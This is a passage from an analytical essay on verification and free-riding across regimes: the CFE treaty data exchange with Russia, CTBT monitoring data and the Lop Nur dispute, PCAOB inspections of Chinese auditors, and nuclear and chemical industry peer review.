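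The State Department was more worried about precedent. It wanted to challenge even militarily insignificant violations so that other governments would not conclude they could disregard such agreements "at will".

### What stopped in November 2011

NATO's leaders said in 2009, and again in November 2010, that a situation in which they implemented the treaty and Russia did not "cannot continue indefinitely". The State Department reported that Russia had shown "new flexibility" in the 2010 talks, but the talks had stalled by mid-2011. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Suspends CFE Treaty Implementation* reports that Russia would not accept that foreign troops need the host country's consent, or resume compliance with the original treaty.

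On 22 November 2011, about three weeks before the next exchange, the United States announced that it would stop providing data to Russia. State Department spokeswoman Victoria Nuland, who had led the American side in the talks, said it was no longer in the country's interest "to continue to provide data that is not reciprocated", as VOA's *US Curbs Conventional Arms Cooperation With Russia* reported.

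In their notices, the American, British and Dutch governments said they would send Russia no information in the annual exchange and no notifications during the year, and would accept no inspections that it requested. They would still carry out all their obligations to the other parties. The measures would last only as long as Russia failed to perform its own obligations, and Washington said it would resume full implementation if Russia did the same. The allies also meant to tell Russia voluntarily about any "significant" changes in their forces in Europe, according to the Eurasia Daily Monitor's *US, NATO Acknowledge Russian Kill of CFE Treaty*.

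The Dutch Treaty Database lists sixteen NATO members that made statements to this effect on 22 November. Georgia announced a week later that it would do the same, and Moldova gave notice on 13 December, so at least 18 states withheld data from Russia. The total was probably 24, because six other NATO members were party to the treaty and the Eurasia Daily Monitor describes the step as a collective NATO decision, which members announced separately on 22 and 29 November. That would leave only Armenia, Azerbaijan, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine still dealing with Russia as before.

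### The copies that went to Belarus

Fox News described the end of the data exchange with Russia as "mostly symbolic". The United States and its allies would keep giving the same information to the other parties, including Russia's ally Belarus, which could pass it to Russia. Richter suspected Russia's allies of doing this, but it is not publicly known whether Belarus did.

In the model, L was 1 until November 2011, because Russia received everything the NATO members sent to anyone. Suppose that 24 states then withheld their data, that each state's data was worth 1 to Russia, and that Belarus passed on four-fifths of it. Russia would have lost 4.8, instead of the 24 it would have lost if Belarus had passed on nothing. To recover the 4.8, it would have had to admit inspectors again and accept limits on where it could station troops within its own borders, which were one of its main objections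 to the treaty.

Less information leaked to Russia through inspections than through the data exchange. A Belarusian officer could hand over a table of figures without losing anything, but could not give a Russian officer his place on a visit to an American base. Belarusian inspectors could still report what they saw on their own visits, so Russia may have learned something from inspections too, but only about the sites that Belarus chose and could afford to visit.

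The allies could have stopped Russia from getting the data this way only by withholding it from Belarus as well. They had no good reason to do that in 2011, because Belarus was admitting inspectors, although it disputed the boundaries of some of its sites. NATO members other than the United States carried out ten inspections there in the first eleven months of 2010, including five that Belarus did not have to accept and that the visiting states paid for. Withholding the data from Belarus would have put such inspections at risk to keep Russia from information of modest military value.

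In March 2015, Russia stopped attending the consultative group, the treaty's governing body, and asked Belarus to represent its interests there. Belarus agreed to do so "impartially and with no prejudice to its own position", BelTA reported. NATO members were now sending their figures to the state that represented Russia, and most continued even after Belarus had supported the invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

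The Czech Republic and Poland eventually stopped applying parts of the treaty to Belarus, the Czechs in 2022 and the Poles in March 2023. Belarus responded in October 2023 by suspending the treaty towards those two countries alone, then extended the suspension to everyone in 2024. Analysts at Belarus in Focus suggested that it had held back at first because it hoped to keep collecting information on Western troop numbers. If so, Belarus valued the data as insiders do in the model, and its interest in the data had helped keep it open to inspection.

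### Withholding from one party among thirty

Under international law, a state injured by a breach may respond with a countermeasure, which means not performing one of its own obligations in order to induce the offender to comply. It must direct the countermeasure at the offender alone and lift it once the offender complies. The notices of 2011 follow this pattern closely. Britain said in its notice that it hoped withholding data would "encourage" Russia to return, and the United States later called its own steps "lawful countermeasures".

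A second possible ground was the rule on material breach in Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. When one party to a multilateral treaty commits a material breach, the others may suspend the treaty towards it in whole or in part if they all agree, which in this case would have required the consent of Belarus and Armenia. A single state may act on its own if the breach specially affects it or radically changes every party's position. Britain and Turkey had reserved the right in 2007 and early 2008 to treat Russia's suspension as a material breach. Russia had a veto in the consultative group, so the group could not settle the matter and each government gave its own notice.

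Whichever ground the allies chose, they could withhold only what they owed to Russia separately, such as data and access for its inspectors. They could not exceed a limit on tanks towards Russia while respecting the same limit towards Ukraine. The United States and Britain therefore kept to the numerical ceilings, and Russia still benefited from a cap on NATO's forces though it no longer considered itself bound by any cap of its own.

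This harmed NATO less than it might seem. Graef told Rosa Hernández in 2023 that the overall ceilings were still far above the amount of equipment the parties had. Only Poland, which was planning large purchases, might become a partial exception. But the allies withheld the part of the treaty that they could divide between parties, which was not necessarily the part Russia would have missed most.

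### The end of the arrangement

Russia gave notice of withdrawal on 9 June 2023, citing NATO's enlargement and calling Finland's accession the last straw. The withdrawal took effect on 7 November. The same day, NATO declared that it would be "unsustainable" for its members to abide by the treaty while Russia did not. The United States suspended the whole treaty with every other party from 7 December, and the other NATO members did the same over the following months.

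This time the governments relied mainly on a fundamental change of circumstances. Germany explained in its notice that its obligations had become largely unilateral and had lost "their most substantial reward". The ceilings had also begun to matter. The State Department said suspension would remove restrictions on planning, deployments and exercises (Giveh and Kimball, 2023, *NATO Allies Suspend Participation in CFE Treaty*).

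Several allies stressed that they had suspended the treaty rather than left it, so that they could return if circumstances changed. Their argument resembled Russia's in 2008 but had a firmer basis, because the Vienna Convention expressly allows a state to suspend a treaty when a fundamental change of circumstances would entitle it to withdraw. Russia had tried to derive a similar right from a withdrawal clause that did not mention suspension.

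This reduced the allies' access to states that had never refused them inspection. The treaty had given the allies verified information about Armenia, Azerbaijan, Kazakhstan and Moldova, as well as Belarus. Governments could still exchange data voluntarily, and several NATO members announced which provisions they would continue to observe. Moldova suspended the treaty in 2024, and Kazakhstan followed in December 2025.

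### Whether patience or withholding worked

Neither approach brought Russia back. In its notice of November 2023, the United States conceded that years of effort, including the countermeasures, had "not persuaded Russia to abandon its destructive path". Russia's flexibility in 2010 is the best evidence for patience, but relations between Washington and Moscow were generally improving that year, and the data may have had nothing to do with it. After the allies began withholding data in 2011, Russia made no visible move towards compliance and then left the consultative group.

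Critics at the time thought the allies had waited too long. The Daily Signal called the American step "late and absolutely inadequate". New START, the American-Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, is a rough test of that criticism. Russia suspended it in February 2023. The United States called that suspension invalid too, but it withheld its own half-yearly data in March and had stopped sending most notifications by June. It could move quickly because the treaty had only two parties. Washington had no allies to coordinate and no obligations to compliant members to protect, and the simpler rule on breach applied. Each side still had its satellites, but no third country like Belarus was entitled to copies of the data, so neither side could obtain the other's declarations that way.

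Russia did not reverse that suspension in 2023 either. The comparison is imperfect, since by then the two governments were on opposite sides of a war in Ukraine, but it suggests that delay and leakage cannot fully explain the failure of 2011. Russia had left the conventional forces treaty mainly because of NATO's enlargement and the treaty's limits on Russian forces. By 2010 its officials were saying that the existing treaty no longer served Russia's security interests, and NATO's complete figures were unlikely to change their minds.

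The allies' fear that responding in kind would destroy the treaty looks exaggerated in hindsight. After they cut Russia off, the other parties kept exchanging data and admitting inspectors for about twelve more years. The allies could probably have withheld their data from Russia in 2008 and kept the rest of the treaty going just as well, though getting all the NATO governments to agree might have been harder before the talks had failed.

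## Nuclear-test monitoring: states that use the data without accepting inspection

NATO members stopped sending Russia their data four years after it refused inspection. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, however, states that have not accepted inspection have routinely received data for decades. The United States and China have signed the treaty but not ratified it. They have full access to data from its worldwide sensor network without being bound to admit inspectors.

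The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions, however small. It opened for signature in September 1996 but will come into force only when 44 named states, all of which had nuclear power or research reactors at the time, have ratified it. By August 2025, 187 states had signed and 178 had ratified, including 35 of the 44, according to the *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) of the CTBTO, the treaty's organisation in Vienna.

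Nine of the 44 required ratifications are missing. Good Morning America lists the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel as having signed but not ratified the treaty, and India, Pakistan and North Korea as having done neither. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023 but remains a signatory. The count had not changed by 2026, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*.

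### Sensors now, inspections later

CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2022) provides for a network of 321 stations and 16 laboratories. Of the stations, 170 measure shaking in the ground, 11 listen for sound in the oceans, 60 detect very low-pitched sound in the air, and 80 sample the air for radioactive particles. The network was supposed to be ready when the treaty came into force, so in November 1996 the signatories set up a Preparatory Commission, now known as the CTBTO, to build it and run it provisionally. By February 2026 the commission had certified 307 of the 337 facilities.

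On-site inspection is the other main layer. Any party could request an inspection of any other, and a 51-member council would have 96 hours to approve it by at least 30 votes. Inspectors would arrive within six days of the request. They could search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres for 60 days, which could be extended by up to 70 more, and could drill if the council agreed. The host could protect secrets unrelated to a nuclear explosion but could not refuse the inspection.

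None of this can happen before the treaty comes into force. Meanwhile the commission has trained about 240 stand-in inspectors and held large rehearsals in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014. It planned another for 2026 in Namibia, after Sri Lanka dropped out as host.

Article IV of the treaty gives all parties "the equal right of verification" and "the equal obligation to accept verification". Until the treaty comes into force, a signatory can have much of the right without the obligation. Yet the 178 states that have ratified it are no more open to inspection today than the United States is. They have promised to admit inspectors later, and any one of the nine holdouts can delay that indefinitely for everyone by not ratifying. A holdout also gives up the ability to demand an inspection of a state it suspects.

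### Who may see the recordings

The treaty promises the network's data to "States Parties", meaning states that have ratified it, once it is in force. The CTBTO Preparatory Commission's *Annex 9, Decision on access to IMS data and IDC products* (1998) covers access until then. Every signatory, whether or not it has ratified, has what the CTBTO's web page *International Data Centre* describes as "the right of full access to all monitoring data and data bulletins".

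Many signatories make little use of this right. In 2025, 153 of them had authorised users, about 2,000 people in all, and 34 had none. In its annual report for 2025, the CTBTO (2026) describes a programme to give every signatory the means to receive and analyse the data.

A state that has not signed has no such right. According to CTBTO's *Secure Web Portal*, only a signatory can nominate users for an account, and it must do so through official channels. India, Pakistan and North Korea therefore have no accounts of their own. Some data reach people outside governments on narrower terms:

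- Researchers can apply for recordings from a particular period and area. The CTBTO reviews the proposal and requires a confidentiality contract. Researchers from 33 countries had signed 225 such contracts between 2011 and 2025. A separate policy, CTBTO's *Procedures for Access to IMS Data and IDC Products by Contractors* (2022), excludes analyses of specific verification cases.
- Recognised tsunami-warning centres receive seismic and underwater data from about 120 stations, under 21 arrangements with 20 countries. The centres say that the data help them to issue faster warnings.
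- The general public gets the organisation's statements, which sometimes include the time, place and size of an event.

Non-signatories still have some access to data. Each station belongs to its host state, and the treaty does not restrict the exchange of data for scientific purposes, so a host may be able to share its own recordings. Non-signatories' own seismometers will also record a large explosion in another country. India and Pakistan mainly lack the combined recordings of the whole network and the analysis done in Vienna.

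### What each state learned from a North Korean test

On 3 September 2017 North Korea carried out its sixth and largest nuclear test, which the data centre in Vienna located from 189 seismic detections. The centre works to a fixed timetable. One hour after an event, its computers send signatories a first list of detected events, based on data from the main seismic and underwater stations. The centre then requests recordings from the auxiliary seismic stations and issues fuller lists four and six hours after the event. Analysts check the results and publish a bulletin within two days.

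The centre placed the 2017 explosion within an area of 109 square kilometres. For North Korea's first test, in October 2006, it had only 22 detections and could narrow the location to an area of 880 square kilometres at best. The estimate improved partly because new stations had been added and partly because the later explosion was more powerful.

The United States, China and Israel had not ratified the treaty, but they had the right to the same lists and recordings as Japan and Germany, which had. North Korea, which conducted the test, had no account in Vienna. India and Pakistan had to rely on their own instruments, other governments, and announcements by the organisation or North Korea.

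By staying outside the treaty, North Korea avoided inspection but not detection. Refusing to sign does little to hide a state's tests, because seismic waves cross its border even if it keeps observation aircraft out of its airspace. Seismic recordings can show that an explosion has occurred but not that it was nuclear, and radioactive particles or gases may take days or weeks to reach a station, if they reach one at all. Inspectors could have looked for evidence at the site. Even in 2006, when the estimated location of the test covered 880 square kilometres, the area would have been within the treaty's size limit for an inspection.

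### Paying without being inspected

The signatories share the cost of the network on the United Nations scale, adjusted for the states that have not signed. *Regular Programme Contributions* (2026), from the UN's food agency, FAO, lists similar rates, including 22% for the United States and about 20% for China. Applied to the CTBTO's 2025 budget of $139.31 million, these rates would come to about $31 million and $28 million. Russia's rate is lower than France's 3.9%, so its bill would be less than $5.4 million. India, Pakistan and North Korea owe nothing because they have not signed.

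A state that pays a fifth of the bill is not free-riding on the sensors in the ordinary sense. The three large holdouts also host facilities, and the United States has given the data centre software and helped to improve the detection of radioactive gases. Some American critics think their country pays too much. The Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, complains of "double billing", because the Defense Department pays to run the American stations while US dues also subsidise other countries' stations. The complaint has some merit, since under the treaty the organisation should cover the running costs of the main stations. But Hudson goes too far in suggesting that the United States may be the only country to pay for its own stations, because all host countries normally pay for their own auxiliary seismic stations, of which there are 120.

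However, states do not always pay the dues they owe. According to CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026), Russia had paid its 2025 dues in full by the end of that year, two years after revoking its ratification, but the United States had not. By 9 August 2026, China and Russia had paid part of their 2026 dues, while the United States was not listed as having paid in full or in part.

The Washington Times (2007) reported an earlier case, in which the United States lost its vote in the organisation after running up $38 million in arrears. Officials in Vienna worried that other countries might do the same. Under the commission's founding rules, a signatory that has not paid in full within a year of being billed loses its vote, but the rules contain no provision on its access to data. A government that values the data more than its vote therefore has little to lose by falling behind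 on payments.

Paying for the monitoring system and accepting inspection are separate burdens and should be assessed separately. Russia paid its share in 2025 but refused inspection, while a ratifier with unpaid dues has accepted inspection but leaves others to pay for the sensors. The United States' unpaid dues, while they remain unpaid, are a better example of free-riding than its use of the data without ratifying, because no other state is undergoing inspections either and so there are no inspection findings for it to use.

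### The dispute over Lop Nur

In late 2025 President Trump accused Russia and China of conducting nuclear tests and said he had ordered American testing "on an equal basis". Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, responded on 30 October that its monitoring network "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet" (CTBTO, 2025).

On 6 February 2026 the United States accused China of carrying out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. Floyd replied the same day that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time, according to JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), an analysis by a Japanese research institute. But in his statement, published by the CTBTO (2026), he also said the network could detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the force of the Hiroshima bomb. This is a much weaker capability than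 he had promised in October. A state that wanted to test in secret would presumably try to keep its explosions below 500 tonnes.

China denied the accusation. In an interview published by its Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, said that Floyd had "immediately" clarified that the network had found no such event.

On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, gave the time of the alleged test as 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time and its magnitude as 2.75, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reported that the signal came from PS23, a network station in Kazakhstan. Floyd confirmed that the network had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, near the Chinese test site at Lop Nur. Both were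 far below the 500-tonne level, and he said in a statement that day that nobody could determine their cause with confidence from these data alone (CTBTO, 2026). He added that states could use the treaty's procedures for such disputes only after it came into force.

Each side therefore relied on a monitoring network after helping to block the inspections meant to accompany it. The United States used a signal from a station in a third country, and China used the organisation's account of the network's findings. Neither country could request an inspection or be required to accept one.

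Inspectors might not have settled the matter anyway. The accusation came more than five years after the event, by which time the short-lived radioactive gases that help identify a nuclear explosion would have decayed. Floyd's coordinates for the two events are also about 59 kilometres apart. A single inspection area may not extend more than 50 kilometres in any direction, and no state has to accept two inspections at once. The coordinates of such weak events are probably rough, so the true distance could be smaller. A prompt inspection would have had a better chance, and the prospect of one might deter a small test.

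### Whether closing the data would bring ratifications

In the earlier model's terms, the leak rate L for the network's recordings is 1 for any state that has signed, so a signatory that refuses to ratify still receives all of them. Critics of open access can argue that the organisation is giving up its best inducement to ratify. It could instead adopt a contributors-only rule and send recordings only to states that have ratified.

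Suppose that eight of the nine holdouts have ratified and the last must decide. It values the recordings at 5, the right to request inspections of others at 2, and opening its own territory to inspection at −4. It pays the same dues in either case. If states can get the recordings without ratifying, it gets 5 by refusing and 5 + 2 − 4 = 3 by ratifying, so it refuses. If only ratifiers received the recordings, it would get nothing by refusing and 3 by ratifying, so it would ratify.

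The rule could be even more attractive to a state that is not the last to ratify, because that state would get the recordings as soon as it ratified but face no inspection until all the others had ratified too. The threat of withholding the recordings might therefore work on a holdout with modest monitoring capabilities of its own.

Withholding the data would probably not work on the United States, Russia or China, which have their own satellites and seismic instruments. If the recordings are worth only 1 to the last holdout, ratifying brings it 1 + 2 − 4 = −1, and it refuses even when refusing means losing the data. The organisation might then also lose that state's dues and stations, which matter more here than in most regimes. The United States and China together owe about two-fifths of the budget, and a network that has to locate explosions anywhere needs stations in as many places as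 possible. The 89 host states own and operate the stations and could disconnect them.

India and Pakistan have had no right to the data since the network began, and neither has signed the treaty. This is weak evidence that exclusion does not persuade states to sign, because their objections to the treaty may outweigh anything the network could offer. Exclusion may matter more to governments with little interest in nuclear testing, for whom tsunami warnings and other civil uses are a reason to join, but those governments are not the ones delaying the treaty's entry into force.

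Wide access also makes the findings harder to dismiss. When the United States pointed to a signal from Kazakhstan, other signatories could examine the same recording. China could more easily have rejected the signal as an American invention if only the United States and its friends had been able to see it. A rule limiting access to states that have ratified the treaty would have excluded both parties to the Lop Nur dispute. The data centre leaves the final judgement about any event to the member states, so its influence depends on many governments being able to check its work.

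Floyd has suggested that the United States, Russia and China ratify together, so that none of them has to go first. Six other states would still have to ratify. The treaty's text limits the data to parties, but only once the treaty is in force, which requires all 44 listed states to ratify. The limit therefore cannot be used to bring in the nine that have not. It could still discourage one of the 44 from withdrawing later, since a state that left would lose its right to the recordings.

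## Financial audits: firms that sold in US markets while closed to US inspectors

The test-ban organisation can withhold little that the United States or China badly needs. American financial regulators control access to US stock markets, which is more valuable. For years they let companies sell shares there even though Chinese authorities blocked US inspections of the companies' auditors. In December 2020 Congress threatened to bar such companies from trading, and two years later US inspectors had read the auditors' files.

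### What an uninspected auditor gained

A company that sells shares to the American public must publish accounts audited by an independent accounting firm. After the frauds at Enron and other large companies, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee the auditors. Any firm that audits a US-listed company must register with the board and let its inspectors read working papers and question staff. The rule, as quoted in the finance magazine CFO, applies to foreign firms "in the same manner and to the same extent" as US firms. According to *PCAOB international inspections*, the board had inspected firms in 53 foreign jurisdictions by 2021 and had cooperation arrangements with the regulators of 25 of them.

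China was the main exception. In 2009 its securities regulator, the CSRC, issued rules that limited American regulators, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022). The two sides signed a memorandum in 2013 and kept negotiating. The PCAOB (2021) reported that Chinese authorities insisted they could give access only under a cooperative agreement, but repeatedly took positions that prevented such agreements from being completed or carried out. By the end of 2021 the board had never completed a full inspection of a firm based in mainland China, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Designates China and Hong Kong Unavailable for Audit Investigations*. Yet in the 13 months to September 2021, 15 registered firms in mainland China and Hong Kong signed audit reports for 191 public companies, together worth about $1.9 trillion.

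In the treaty cases, outsiders wanted to know what inspectors had found out about other states. A Chinese audit firm had no such interest in the board's findings on other auditors. The board publishes most of those findings anyway, so in the model's terms L is 1 for everybody. The firm and its clients benefited from investors' trust in American markets, which inspections of other firms helped to sustain. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett found in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* that investors respond more strongly to a company's earnings news once its auditor is under public oversight, presumably because they find the figures more believable. An investor who assumed that every auditor of a US-listed company was open to inspection would have given a Chinese company some of that trust without good reason.

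The uninspected firms avoided scrutiny but saved little money, since a fee on listed companies and brokers pays for most of the board's work. In 2026 the fee raises $306 million towards a budget of $362.1 million, according to Newsfile's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget and Accounting Support Fee* (2026).

### Who made the decisions

A government that refuses inspection under an arms treaty protects its own secrets and bears the consequences itself. With audits, different parties made the decisions and bore their effects. Chinese authorities blocked the inspectors, while the audit firms chose to register in the United States and accept US-listed clients, and the clients chose to raise money there. American regulators chose to let this continue, much as the hospital in Cullity's example treats tax evaders.

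The board blamed the authorities and not the firms, which was partly fair because a mainland firm could not simply hand over its papers against its own government's orders. But the firm chose to take on American-listed clients, and it earned fees from audits that it knew the board could not inspect. The government kept papers about state-owned companies and sensitive industries from foreigners, while shareholders bore much of the risk of a bad audit.

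### What the studies show about the cost

*Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared foreign auditors of companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator. Some governments admitted the board's inspectors and others did not. American data offer no such comparison, because the board can inspect every American auditor of a listed company. Auditors open to inspection produced better audits by measures such as how often they warned that a client might not survive or reported weak internal controls. The difference appeared in countries with and without their own audit regulator, so local supervision does not seem to be a full substitute for US inspection.

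This is an association, and the countries that shut out inspectors may differ from the others in ways that also affect audits, such as how readily courts punish negligent auditors. The study supports the view that shareholders of companies with uninspected auditors got weaker protection, but it does not show how much they lost.

*Real Effects of PCAOB International Inspections* (Shroff 2019) examines how companies in 35 countries outside the United States responded when the PCAOB reported no deficiencies in their auditor. It uses difference-in-differences, which here means comparing how these companies changed after the report with how another group changed over the same period. The companies responded by raising additional outside capital worth 1.4% of their assets and increasing investment by 0.5% of assets.

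Companies' accounts usually become better and more credible at the same time, so it is hard to tell which change investors are rewarding. In an early draft, Shroff used timing to separate the two, since inspections first improved companies' reporting and only later made it more credible.

A company whose auditor was closed to inspection could not obtain a clean inspection report, so the company itself bore part of the cost of its government's refusal. However, the 1.4% gain follows only from a good result, which many auditors do not get, so the average gain from opening a country to inspection could be much smaller.

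Clients also seem to prefer inspected auditors. *Regulatory oversight and auditor market share* (Aobdia and Shroff, 2020) compared firms within the same country and found that non-US auditors gained 4% to 6% in market share after an inspection. This suggests that uninspected firms could free-ride only partly on trust, because the market trusted them less. But clients can penalize an auditor for being closed to inspection only if they can hire one that is open. The board could not fully inspect any mainland firm, so companies that wanted a mainland auditor did not have that option.

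China's refusal to allow inspections probably harmed investors in China too. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied companies from 55 countries that were not listed in the United States but used auditors registered with the board. An auditor's first inspection improved its audits of these companies too, beyond any effect of expecting an inspection. If Chinese audit firms would have responded in the same way, the refusal left people who bought shares in Shanghai with worse audits.

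These studies leave out possible harm to other companies. A scandal at one badly audited Chinese company could make investors warier of foreign companies in general, including those whose auditors are inspected. Nuclear operators and chemical companies have similar reasons to worry about the reputations of others in their industries.

### How the trading ban works

Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act in December 2020. The PCAOB must now decide at least once a year whether a foreign authority is preventing it from fully inspecting the audit firms in that authority's territory. If so, the SEC identifies companies whose annual reports include an audit report signed by one of those firms. Under the original Act, a company identified for three consecutive years would face a ban on trading its shares in US markets.

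The ban therefore punishes the auditor's clients for something their government did. A client could try to avoid the ban by changing auditors, but only the authorities could give US inspectors access to the files.

The board issued its first decisions in December 2021, against mainland China and Hong Kong. Conventus Law (2022) reported that the board named 35 mainland firms and 28 Hong Kong firms, including affiliates of all the "Big Four" international networks. Since 2021 counted as the first year, the earliest bans would have followed in 2024.

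The board can also name a single blocked auditor, in which case only that auditor's clients face the ban. A decision against a whole jurisdiction threatens every company with an auditor there. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Statement on Potential Delisting of Chinese Companies* points out that the rules set no minimum number of blocked audits for the broader decision. A refusal over one sensitive company could therefore put all the others at risk.

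### The agreement and the first inspections

On 26 August 2022 the board signed an agreement with the CSRC and China's finance ministry. Fried and Groswald Ozery (2024) set out its main terms, as the board reported them. The board alone would choose which firms to inspect, and its staff would see complete audit papers and could question everyone involved in an audit.

To check this, more than 30 PCAOB staff worked in Hong Kong for nine weeks from September to November, according to the PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022). They inspected KPMG Huazhen, a mainland firm, and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) in Hong Kong. They deliberately chose kinds of audit that China had previously withheld, including those of large state-owned companies. They began with five audits, then added two more, one for each firm, where the firm had worked on an audit that another firm signed. They added an eighth after one of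 the firms disclosed new information on the first day.

The inspectors also asked for documents in two batches, one halfway through and one at the end, to check that they could take away papers they had seen in Hong Kong. Chinese authorities met both deadlines and redacted nothing. On 15 December 2022 the board withdrew its decisions from the previous year, which reset the countdown to a ban.

In May 2023, the PCAOB reported serious deficiencies in all four audits it had inspected at KPMG Huazhen and in three of the four at PwC Hong Kong. Such a deficiency means that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, though the client's accounts may still have been correct. The PCAOB said that the results resembled those of first inspections elsewhere. It had chosen the audits partly for their risk, so the rate of seven in eight is not an estimate for Chinese audits in general.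 KPMG Huazhen told CNN (2023) that it accepted the findings and had taken steps to address them.

Some criticisms remained private, because by law the board publishes weaknesses in a firm's quality control only if the firm fails to correct them within a year. This gives firms a reason to fix problems quickly, but in the meantime investors may be relying on an auditor whose faults they cannot see.

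The two firms accounted for 40% of the market served by mainland and Hong Kong auditors of US-listed companies. The board expected to have covered 99% of that market by the end of 2023. It also penalised three partners of KPMG in China, according to a March 2024 Caixin report linked in Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026).

### Whether the threat produced the access

Erica Williams, then the PCAOB's chair, said the access was "only possible because of the leverage Congress created". The dates fit her claim. According to the *Statement on PCAOB’s Determinations Regarding Public Accounting Firms* (2022), it took more than 15 years and an act of Congress to secure full compliance. The CSRC began helping with the board's document requests in April 2022, four months after the first decisions against China and four months before the agreement.

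But the board had reason to flatter Congress, which had given it more leverage, and the timing alone does not rule out other causes. China's economy was slowing in 2022, which gave its leaders another reason to reassure foreign investors.

Other governments had agreed to inspections without the threat of a trading ban. Between January 2011 and November 2017, the board announced 16 agreements with foreign regulators that had previously barred its inspectors, according to *The Valuation Impact of PCAOB International Inspections on U.S. Multinational Corporations*. In the same period, negotiations with China produced a memorandum but no regular inspections. The most likely explanation is that diplomacy was enough for governments with limited objections, but China needed a stronger reason because it was more worried about what the audit papers would reveal.

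The Act could have changed the Chinese government's mind by making its companies' US listings depend on inspection. Suppose the government valued the listings at 10 and the secrecy of the companies' audit papers at 6. Before the Act, it could refuse inspection and keep both, worth 16, whereas admitting the inspectors would leave it with only the listings, worth 10. Under a trading ban, refusing would leave it with only the secrecy, worth 6, so it would do better to admit them. A ban that is three years away puts less pressure on the government, because it can keep both benefits in the meantime. Congress cut the period to two years in December 2022, after the board had declared its access complete, so the change can only have helped to preserve that access.

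The threat is weaker against companies that have less need of a US listing, such as those that can raise money just as easily in Hong Kong. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. If secrecy was part of the reason, some of the companies with the most sensitive papers avoided future inspections. The board still inspected the audits of large state-owned companies that autumn, so the agreement was not limited to harmless cases.

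The threat of exclusion was probably decisive in China. It succeeded where a rule about data might have failed because the United States could actually withhold market access, and Beijing had no substitute for it in the way that a satellite can substitute for shared data. It also helped that one authority could end the obstruction for every firm at once.

### The position in 2026

The access has lasted four years. In October 2026 Demetrios Logothetis became the first PCAOB chairman to visit mainland China since the agreement took effect. He watched an inspection in Shanghai, and on 14 October he met the head of the CSRC and a deputy finance minister in Beijing. Yicai's *证监会主席吴清与财政部副部长郭婷婷共同会见美国公众公司会计监督委员会主席洛戈泰斯* (2026) reported that they discussed continuing their cooperation. According to Caixin, the American side repeated that it would not lower its standards for inspections in China.

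*US top auditor visits China for inspections* (China Economic Review, 2026) noted that the visit came as Washington was stepping up its scrutiny of the agreement. The SEC also cut the board's 2026 budget by 9.4%. The board can still issue a new decision against China whenever the authorities obstruct it, but it has to carry out enough inspections to notice the obstruction.

A separate campaign in Congress could weaken the bargain. In July 2026 Representative John Moolenaar and Senator Rick Scott asked the SEC to consider restricting access to US markets for companies that the Defense Department lists as Chinese military companies. The department had added 65 names in June, Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar* (2026) reported. The lawmakers object that American investors may be helping to fund China's armed forces, and opening an auditor's files would not address that concern.

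The threat of exclusion gives China a reason to admit inspectors only if admitting them keeps its companies in the market. In the example above, suppose the United States might ban the companies on security grounds even if China cooperates. If the chance of a ban exceeds 40%, the listings are worth less than 6 to the Chinese government, and it does better to refuse inspection and keep its secrets. The danger to the agreement therefore depends on how many of the listings Beijing values belong to companies on the Pentagon's list.

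## Peer review among nuclear operators and chemical companies

Congress got American inspectors into Chinese audit firms by threatening to shut the firms' clients out of US markets. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private body, has no legal authority over American nuclear operators, but by 2025 every company licensed to run or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belonged to it and admitted its inspectors. American chemical companies created a similar programme, Responsible Care, in 1989. At first no outsider checked whether members followed its rules, and their pollution fell no faster than other companies'.

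Both industries had learned that one company's accident harms the rest. Nuclear operators founded INPO in 1979, after reactor fuel melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Joseph Rees called his 1994 study of INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. Chemical companies acted after several well-publicised accidents, especially the one at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people in 1984. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) reported that favourable opinion of the American chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another.

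These companies therefore share a reputation as well as information. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that when self-regulation fails, the whole industry often suffers. Companies share the benefits of success in the same way, so each has a reason to leave the work to the others.

### How INPO inspects a plant

INPO describes its methods in a chapter of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published in May 2026. INPO has 22 members and a budget of about $110 million, mainly from dues based on each member's number of plants and reactors. A full review has usually needed a team of 18 to 25 people. A smaller team visits halfway between full reviews, so a plant receives one or the other about every two years.

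The reviewers examine areas such as maintenance, engineering, radiation protection and management, and watch operating crews handle simulated emergencies. Many of them work for other operators, which expected to lend INPO about 650 people for short assignments in 2025. The team judges the plant against INPO's "standards of excellence", which often exceed the legal minimum. It then scores the plant from 1 to 5 and reports to the company's chief executive in person.

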